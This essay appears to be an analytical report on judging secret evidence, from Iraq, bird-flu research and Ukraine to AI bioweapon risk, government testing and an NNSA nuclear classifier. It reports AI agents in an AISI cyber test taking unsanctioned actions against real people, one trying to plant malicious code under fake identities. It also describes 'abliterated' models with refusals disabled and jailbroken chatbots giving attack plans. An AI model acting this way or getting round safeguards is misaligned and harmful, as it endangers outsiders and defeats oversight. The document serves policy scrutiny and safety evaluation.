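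The public could not see the evidence behind this reversal but could read both sides' arguments in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly virulent and able to spread through the air. It also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful research.

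The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse "immediately and directly". In their reading, the altered viruses spread through the air and appeared as virulent as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so health officials looking for the laboratory's mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance also could not spot a fast-spreading strain in time.

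The 18 advisers had the same papers and briefing and could question the authors, but they still disagreed about what the viruses could do. Experts may therefore disagree even after seeing the withheld evidence. But because the board published the vote count and the dissenters' reasons, outsiders knew where the experts disagreed, unlike readers of the Iraq white paper.

The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to either paper. This fits the majority's view but is only weak evidence against the minority's, since even a serious risk of misuse may never lead to an attack.

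### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

As Russian troops gathered near Ukraine in the winter of 2021 to 2022, the American and British governments published intelligence conclusions about Moscow's plans. In January the British Foreign Office said Russia was looking to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. On 3 February Ned Price, the US State Department's spokesman, said Russia was planning to fake attacks by Ukrainian forces as a pretext for invasion. One option was a propaganda video with false explosions and corpses, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Press Briefing* (2022).

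The governments did not say how they knew. Anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite pictures, but not the alleged plan for a video. Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022) describes how Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked Price for evidence. Price replied that he had "just delivered" it and asked if Lee wanted a transcript of the briefing.

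Lee objected that the government's assertion was not itself evidence. "You have shown no evidence to confirm that," he told Price, according to the Washington Examiner. Price said the government had declassified the information to deter Russia from using such a video. Lee was not persuaded and brought up the claims about Iraq's weapons, Common Dreams (2022) reported.

Lee was right that a transcript of Price's words could show only that Price had said them. It was also reasonable to give the claim less weight because the same government had been wrong about Iraq, though after 19 years and several changes of leadership it is hard to say how much less.

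On 18 February President Joe Biden said he expected Russia to attack within days. Russia invaded on 24 February, three weeks after Lee's exchange with Price. People who had dismissed the main warning for lack of published proof were wrong about the war.

The invasion did not settle the narrower claims, such as whether Russia had planned the video that Price described. If Russia had dropped the plan because the Americans exposed it, the disclosure would have been a success, but the public would have seen the same thing as if officials had made the plan up. Similarly, Russia never captured Kyiv, so nobody found out whom it would have put in charge. Miller filed a public-records request, *Declassified Intelligence*, for the emails, memos and reports behind Price's claim.

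### Why governments hold back, and who could check for them

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe this reluctance in general terms in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). They argue that governments often want to reveal that another state has broken international rules, but fear exposing commercial secrets or their intelligence sources and methods. For instance, a government that publishes a recorded phone call reveals to the other side that someone is listening, and may never record another.

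They propose using an intermediary, an international organisation that protects secrets well and can receive, analyse and act on the evidence without releasing it widely. The book opens with war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, where proof of who had given an order or where the mass graves lay often had to come from national intelligence agencies. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, their article on nuclear intelligence, applies the argument to states that hold evidence of other countries' violations.

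The bird flu board similarly said there was still a pressing need for a secure way to give sensitive research to people who needed it for public health, and that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, redacting a paper would have kept the details from health officials as well as attackers.

Iraq shows that such an intermediary is of little use to people who will accept only one answer from it. UN weapons inspectors played roughly this role, and American agencies relied heavily on their information until the inspectors left in 1998. The inspectors went back in November 2002, found no active weapons programmes and contradicted some of the American claims. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, many American analysts dismissed the results because they already believed that Iraq was hiding its weapons.

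### How far the comparison with AI goes

The three cases show that secrecy alone is a poor guide to whether a warning is true, though they are too few to show how often secret warnings are true. The US government protected its sources before the wars in Iraq and Ukraine, and it was wrong about Iraq's weapons but right that Russia would invade Ukraine. An official who always trusted secret intelligence, or always rejected it, would have made a large mistake in one of those two cases.

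Listeners could learn more from how each speaker handled doubt. The classified estimate on Iraq was wrong, but a senator who read its caveats and dissents could see that the nuclear case was weak. The bird flu board let its dissenters see everything and then published their objections. The warning that Russia would invade Ukraine within days gave listeners little to examine on 18 February, but it would have embarrassed the speaker by March if Russia had not invaded.

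The main difference between an AI developer and an intelligence agency is that the developer may sell the product it warns about, which gives it commercial reasons to advertise a danger or to hide it. Agencies have interests too, such as their budgets and their standing with the president, but not these commercial ones. A policymaker has to allow for a developer's commercial motives as well as the kind of honest mistakes that were enough to mislead two governments about Iraq.

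In one respect, claims about AI are easier to check than those about Iraq were, because a developer can give the same model to several testers and let each repeat the experiment. American analysts in 2002 could not inspect an Iraqi laboratory again whenever they liked. AI is more like the bird flu research in this way, since the people who had created that hazard were available to answer questions. But a developer usually chooses its testers, and although the intelligence agencies printed dissents in their classified estimate on Iraq, nothing obliges a developer to print those of its testers.

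Warnings about AI are harder to tie to a date. The claim about Ukraine concerned troops already in place, and listeners learned within weeks whether it was true. A warning that some future model could cause a catastrophe may name no date, and nobody wants to test it by waiting for the catastrophe. A developer can still make smaller predictions that would soon prove right or wrong, such as how many months it will take a rival's model to show the same dangerous ability.

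## Bioweapons: private demonstrations in Washington and the public trials

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing steps within two to three years if the trend continued and developers added no safeguards. Many more people would then be able to attempt a large attack.

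Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a fuller briefing in private. He added that the officials and researchers Anthropic had recently briefed, whom he did not name, all found the results disquieting. The public therefore had to rely on his account of his own company's study and of the reactions to it.

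Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators in both parties took the warning seriously. Amodei had given them some reason to believe him, since he also asked for mandatory safety tests and accepted that these might substantially slow AI development, which would include his own company's. But he also named open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's, as one way for attackers to avoid the safeguards of responsible developers.

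His claim could be wrong in at least two ways. A chatbot might know a great deal of biology but tell people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. Or it might be more useful than a search engine but still not help a beginner enough to succeed in the laboratory. Over the next three years, officials watched private demonstrations while researchers published trials, and the demonstrations mostly didn't address either possibility.

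### What officials saw in private

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube when he briefed White House officials in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

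The test tubes showed that Casagrande, a former weapons inspector, could get the ingredients. The officials could not tell from them whether the recipe was right, whether he could have found it without a chatbot, or whether someone without his training could have followed it.

Casagrande's warning was also not independent of Amodei's. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Anthropic had hired the firm he ran, Gryphon Scientific, to spend more than 150 hours probing its chatbot for harmful biological information. An official who heard both men and treated their warnings as independent would probably have counted some evidence twice.

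In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the order contained perhaps surprising provisions on biosecurity and on DNA synthesis, which is making DNA to order. The order came within months of the briefings, but the timing alone cannot show how much the briefings contributed to it.

CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates the risks of AI, later gave about two dozen private showings of an unreleased app in Washington to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. In the app, older models from Google and Anthropic appeared to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous pathogens, and users could click a button to have any step explained. Gross (2025) explains in *AI is making it easier for bad actors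 to create biosecurity threats* that CivAI keeps its biological demonstration private to avoid inspiring anyone.

One of CivAI's founders told TIME that senior staff at a congressional office were shocked to see a model comply, two weeks after an AI company's lobbyists had assured them that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour. The demonstration was good evidence against that assurance, because the guardrails have failed if a model gives instructions instead of refusing, whether or not the instructions would work. However, the lobbyists may have had newer models in mind, which TIME notes are better at resisting such tricks.

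The demonstration was much weaker evidence that the instructions would work. TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, could not judge whether they would. CivAI said that independent experts had found the steps "by and large correct", while Google replied that it could not verify research it had not been able to review. Anthropic's own tests had placed one of the models in the app, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, below the company's threshold for danger. Keeping the app from the public makes sense because it could inspire an attacker, but that is a poor reason to withhold the transcripts from Google's biosecurity staff.

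CivAI also estimates that 30,000 people could have recreated a known dangerous virus with publicly available tools in 2022 and 200,000 in 2025, and it projects 1.5 million for 2028. Lucas Hansen, the co-founder who showed Gross the demonstration, agreed that the work would still take many challenging steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials. The estimates depend on how many people would complete those steps, which nobody can determine from a laptop demonstration.

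On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed briefing where members of the House of Representatives typed questions into AI models themselves. The committee held it with NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security funds. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that NCITE brought American and foreign models without safeguards and concealed their names. Some were "abliterated", meaning that someone had disabled the mechanism that makes a model refuse requests.

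The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative Gabe Evans said the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Hardly anyone in the room could have judged whether that answer was correct, because governments classify much of the information needed to check it.

Biology was a small part of the session at most. Members told reporters that the session dealt largely with crimes such as bombings and mass shootings, and NCITE (2026) lists attacks, explosives and other violent activity among the scenarios. These are poor substitutes for a bioweapon scenario, because making a biological weapon takes laboratory work that a shooting does not.

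NCITE's researchers compared two models by giving both the same request for an attack plan. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one, whose safeguards had been removed, complied. This comparison shows how removing the safeguards changes a model's answers, but not whether those answers would help an attacker more than a search engine would.

The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September to show the models to all of Congress. According to NCITE (2026), a staffer who had received a plan for a terrorist attack asked the chatbot, "Should I do this?", and it told the staffer to go ahead. Pedro Allende, a senior Homeland Security official, said that "seeing is believing" and that no written briefing could replace typing the question yourself.

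A frightening answer would appear on the screen whether or not the plan was any good, so seeing one should barely change an official's view of how dangerous the plan is. But the members did learn about abliterated models, which Representative Don Bacon had not known existed. NCITE counts more than 5,000 of them, up from none in 2023. Anyone can download these models for free, so outsiders can check that part of NCITE's warning without seeing any dangerous answers.

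### What the sceptics asked for

In late 2023 the anonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) looked for evidence that chatbots provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn pointed out that the main obstacle to making atomic bombs is getting refined uranium, so nobody needs to censor physics textbooks.

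The cited work met neither condition. In the experiment that other papers cited most, students without scientific training used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. There was no comparison group using a search engine. The students would have found alarming information even if the chatbots had added nothing, so the result had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost no evidence that the chatbots increased the risk.

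1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence in the set, but they rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. Anthropic had written that its models could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small but growing. 1a3orn asked how small the effect was, and whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online. Anthropic could have answered both questions without helping an attacker. When Semafor asked about the experiments that autumn, the company declined to comment further.

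Some readers who replied to the essay agreed that the controlled experiments were missing, but objected that the policy paper was about future models and recommended assessing them, not banning existing ones. One also thought that an AI that could help cure cancer could probably help with bioterrorism. That is a reasonable guess about where the technology is heading, but it doesn't depend on the secret study.

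Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, had a different objection. She told Semafor that each stage of the work needs different, highly trained specialists. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by working in a laboratory and hard to write down. She thinks an AI model might one day replace some of the specialists' work but could not replicate this hands-on skill.

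Semafor's reporter concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that chatbots would increase the risk, especially compared with a search engine. Casagrande disagreed, saying that the models were developing extremely fast and were much more capable at science than he had expected. He and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could both have been right, since he was describing the models' knowledge rather than people's manual skills, which were her subject.

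### Trials of planning on paper

Researchers soon began to run the comparison that 1a3orn had asked for. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and OpenAI each published a trial in which some people had only the internet and others had an AI model as well. Anthropic ran its own version before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and explained the results in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.)

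| Trial | Who took part | Task | Effect of adding AI to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 12 teams of three | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in how workable experts judged the plans |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
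| Anthropic, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10, with up to two days | Draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Scores about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and far fewer critical failures |

The 2024 results supported the sceptics, at least for the models of 2023. They could not rule out a modest effect, since RAND had only four teams in each condition and some of its participants used models that refused to help. Anthropic removed its model's safeguards for the trial, which better shows the most a model can do. Its model was also much newer, which Anthropic gave as the reason its result differed from that of an earlier study with a similar design that had found no significant effect.

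By 2025, the search-engine objection was much weaker for written plans. The trial did not show that anyone could carry out a plan, and Anthropic called such tests imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

Outsiders can see more of this trial than of the study behind Amodei's testimony, though not all of it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records that two outside firms supplied the participants and that Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial for the six other developers it covered. Anthropic published the design and the scores but withheld the plans and the detailed marking scheme. Both could help an attacker, which is a plausible reason to keep them secret. But without them, a reader cannot judge whether a plan with 2.5 times the score would be 2.5 times as dangerous or just better organised.

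Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, including filters that block a narrow range of dangerous information. The company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections, but had added them because it could no longer rule this out. The filters were a fairly small burden on the company, but accepting that burden is somewhat better evidence of what Anthropic believed than the testimony was. OpenAI took a similar step two months later by treating its ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology (Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025)).

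Further evidence came from the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of questions designed by the nonprofit SecureBio about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts. METR (2026) cites this result as the background to later laboratory work.

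This bears on the argument about tacit knowledge, because troubleshooting is a large part of what people were thought to learn only through lab work, and a model seems able to put some of it into words. But the test measured a model answering expert questions, and a beginner may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. A month after Anthropic's decision, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) discussed this gap between the published tests and the danger they were meant to measure.

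### Beginners in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, though eight people are too few to settle that.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, in a fully equipped laboratory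 but without instructions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% versus 55%), a difference that just missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

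The headline result is less reassuring than it looks because so few participants finished. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It would have found nothing significant about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference. An official who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the same reasoning would lower the chance of a tripling from 50% to about 22%.

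These results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection fairly well. Models often gave participants wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. But even without AI, far more beginners than the researchers had expected succeeded at growing cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

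Experts had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 forecasters with strong records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. The forecasters were wrong about both groups, even though they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Officials should bear that in mind when they ask a biosecurity expert to vouch for a demonstration.

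Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They made the work easier than in real life by providing the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and by splitting the work into separate tasks. Other features of the study may have made the AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had only four hours of training in using it, 40% of the AI group never showed it a picture of their work, and most of the models are now well over a year old.

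Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Someone who already knows some biology can ask better questions and catch more mistakes. In a 2026 trial for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on planning tasks. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) considers the laboratory trial alongside another from the same month, in which AI made beginners about four times as accurate at answering biology questions on a computer. The trials therefore show fairly consistently that recent models help people with the written part of the work, and the remaining doubt is mostly about whether they help with laboratory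 work.

The laboratory trial is also the easiest of these studies to check. Participants worked with a harmless virus, so the researchers could publish the tasks, the pass marks and the results at each stage. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity and national security considered the risks and approved publication. The trial received industry money through the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up. The forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the participants started, so a sponsor would have found it hard to change the measure afterwards to get a more alarming or more comforting result.

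The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He was broadly right about knowledge, since by the spring of 2025 a model could outdo most specialists on a hard written test in their own field. His larger claim, that AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack, has less support. The laboratory trial is some evidence against it for beginners using the models of mid-2025, but provides little evidence about trained people or later models. The absence of an attack does not refute his forecast, because he assumed that developers would add no safeguards, and they added some. Readers still have only the conclusions of the 2023 study, so they cannot tell whether it gave him good grounds for the forecast or he just extrapolated well.

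### The argument in late 2026

Private testimony has continued alongside the trials. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes a test that the microbiologist David Relman ran for a major AI company. The chatbot offered attack ideas that Relman had not thought to ask for, with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. Relman advises the government on biosecurity, so he could judge the answers far better than the members of Congress at NCITE's laptops. His reaction is good evidence that a model can surprise an expert, but weaker evidence of how much it would help someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

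In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private says their greatest fear is a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly and silently to stop. This makes it less likely that the public warnings are only advertising, though people who talk to journalists expect the substance of what they say to be published. It doesn't make the warnings more accurate, because the executives could all be sincere but relying on the same few tests. Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely. It also cited a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of AI's dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 12%. That estimate covers much more than biology, since the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage.

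Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, was more sceptical in a June 2026 interview. According to Legis1, she said that biology is complex, that chatbots were not yet coming up with new ideas, and that someone would still have to make and test any design an AI produced. The point about new ideas applies to fears of an entirely new pathogen, but not to the worry behind CivAI's app, which was about existing pathogens and published research. The point about making and testing applies to both, and the laboratory trial gives it some support.

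The developers' main public request that summer was about this physical stage. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with senior AI executives from Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter on the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) describes it as a rare joint effort by competitors. mHealthSpot's *OpenAI and Anthropic join push to block AI-assisted bioweapons development* explains that the signatories asked Congress to tighten the rules on synthetic DNA, which people can order online.

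The letter gains little credibility as an admission against interest, because the rules would fall mainly on companies that sell DNA. Amodei had asked for more in 2023, when he wanted compulsory tests for models like his own. Still, the request is easier to assess than most of what officials had heard in private. Screening DNA orders would hinder an attacker whether they learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course, so legislators can weigh its cost against the general risk of biological attack without knowing how much a chatbot adds.

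They would be filling a gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the United States has no single, overarching law on biosecurity, and that enforceable penalties cover only certain organisms and toxins. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House was trying to rebuild defences against biological attack after its own staff cuts had depleted the government's expertise. Those cuts presumably also left fewer officials who could judge in a private demonstration whether a chatbot's instructions would work.

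1a3orn would probably not have objected to the developers' request, having suggested in 2023 that access to DNA synthesis might be a bigger obstacle than information. If it is, controlling DNA orders is like controlling uranium and leaving physics textbooks alone. People who disagree about what chatbots can do can still agree on that measure. They cannot set that disagreement aside when deciding whether to restrict the models themselves, because the benefit of restriction depends on how much help a model gives beyond a search engine, and to whom.

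## How British and American government testers report dangerous results

Judging how much a chatbot would help someone build a weapon depends partly on secret knowledge about weapons, and most of the people who have that knowledge work for governments. Rishi Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that developers should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He announced the institute that became AISI and promised to make its work available to the world.

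### The British assessment of 2023

On 26 October 2023, the day of the speech, the government published its own analysis of AI risk, which Sunak called a "highly unusual step". The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three papers: a discussion paper, a set of scenarios up to 2030, and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which used intelligence assessments.

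In that third paper, "unlikely" meant a probability of 25–35%, "highly likely" meant 80–90% and "almost certain" meant at least 95%. It said AI would almost certainly let less skilled attackers do things they previously could not, but was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. It also rated open-source models highly unlikely (10–20%) to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, and they did not do so. One correct forecast proves little, but the paper stated its uncertainty, whereas the Iraq white paper had dropped such hedging from its key findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the same scale in its public assessment of AI and cyber attacks.

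The paper was vaguer about weapons. It said AI could help people assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and that other barriers, such as getting equipment and tacit knowledge, would persist but were falling. It gave no probability for either claim. It was firmer on a related, reassuring point, that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly still hinder terrorists who wanted to use AI for sophisticated attacks. The paper excluded military uses of AI and did not mention nuclear weapons.

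The first danger Sunak named in his speech was that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, while the UK government paper rated digital risks such as hacking and fraud as the most likely and most damaging up to 2025. Both statements can be true, and anyone could compare them that day.

Readers could not tell which judgements depended on secret intelligence. The paper describes its sources in one sentence, as research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources. It has nothing like the box on strengths and weaknesses that British intelligence assessments have carried since the Butler report. Every judgement on weapons may have come from published research, in which case the agencies contributed their skill at weighing evidence but no new evidence.

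The paper also judged it highly likely that governments would not fully know what private companies were doing. AISI's job was to get some of that information for government.

### What AISI publishes

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests of five unnamed language models already in public use. For chemistry and biology, the testers used more than 600 expert-written questions that AISI kept private, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. They compared the models with human experts who could search the web and had up to an hour.

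Keeping such questions private stops developers from training a model to pass. It also protects the public, because an attacker could learn from the questions which steps in making a weapon are difficult. The case for hiding the models' names is weaker. An attacker might use the names to decide which chatbot to try first, but all five were already in public use. Anonymity mostly spared the companies embarrassment, which may have been a condition of their cooperation. It also prevented outside scientists from checking AISI's result by putting different questions to the same model.

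*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Readers should learn what a test covers, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. AISI's readers could learn the first two in outline. The effect on decisions is harder for a body like AISI to report, because the developer decides what to release and may not say whether a government test changed anything.

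AISI has since become more willing to name models. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covered about two years of tests and, among other things, compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. It showed "representative subsets" of the tasks, so readers had to trust AISI that they were representative. AISI published results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 28 September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more prone than the company's earlier models to supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

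AISI's most specific disclosure concerned its own laboratory. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, summarises the findings, which an outsider can check to very different degrees:

| What AISI reported | What an outside reader can do with it |
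|---|---|
| 19 unauthorised actions, in 10 of 122 runs | Work out that about 8% of runs went wrong. Confirming the count takes the transcripts |
| 17 of the 19 involved Claude Mythos 5 | Compare it with other models only by knowing how many runs each one had |
| One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, using fake identities | Look for traces in the project's records, if they know which project it was |
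| AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards | See that 8% is no estimate for ordinary use, but not what the right figure would be |
| Investigators found no real-world harm | Take the investigators' word for it |

With only 122 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, assuming the runs were independent. It counts in the report's favour that AISI was admitting a failure of its own as well as describing the models', since it had set up the test in which agents reached outsiders. Anthropic then acknowledged the episode and said failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed, although its review of AISI's transcripts was still pending in September.

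### Nuclear tests that the developer cannot see

In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, keeps most of its test results even from the model's developer. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. Its experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. A pilot programme running until February 2025 extended the tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA disclosed what the experts found.

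Anthropic explained the terms in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic does not publish the results. The system card shows how differently information moved for each kind of weapon:

| Weapon | Who assessed the risk | What Anthropic received | What the public received |
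|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Anthropic, with outside experts | Its own full results | Designs and many scores, but not some sensitive thresholds and results |
| Chemical | The British and American institutes | The institutes' analysis | A statement that this analysis informed Anthropic's views |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | High-level metrics and guidance | No results |

Anthropic also gave its full assessment, including the sensitive parts, to the outsiders who tested its models before release. So the testers could see more about biology than the public could, and more about nuclear weapons than Anthropic itself could.

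Anthropic did not run its own tests of Claude's nuclear knowledge, so, unusually for an AI company, anything it told legislators about Claude and nuclear weapons would be second-hand. It could report that NNSA seemed satisfied or worried, but probably not which answers had caused the worry or whether a physics textbook contains the same information. A congressional committee with the right clearances would do better to ask NNSA directly.

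The secrecy makes sense because a record of which nuclear answers were correct would itself be weapons information. It is less clear why the public could not be told roughly how Claude did, such as whether it did better than a search engine. NNSA might reply that an attacker could use even that to judge whether Claude was worth trying. Officials could weigh that objection if they knew how detailed the "high-level metrics" were.

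### A tool made from secret knowledge

In August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced that, after a year of testing, NNSA had drawn up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds.

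Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. Anthropic generated these from examples NNSA supplied, and NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

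The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still label all 80 correctly.

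Small error rates matter here because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are harmful. A false-alarm rate of 1% would then produce about 100 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. A second tool, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussion of the news.

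Anthropic reported that the classifier also caught Anthropic staff who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts without knowing the classifier was running. This is a fairer test than one the classifier's builders designed, though the prompts were probably more blatant than a careful attacker's would be. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

The classifier lets people without clearances use secret knowledge. Anthropic offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a company can adopt it without learning why a given phrase is on NNSA's list. But a policymaker can learn little from it about how dangerous Claude was. NNSA would probably want a monitor for nuclear conversations whether current models were already dangerous or only might become dangerous, so its decision to help build one is weak evidence either way.

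The partnership was also vulnerable to political disputes. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration told all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could use Claude without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It did not concern nuclear safety testing, but an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology.

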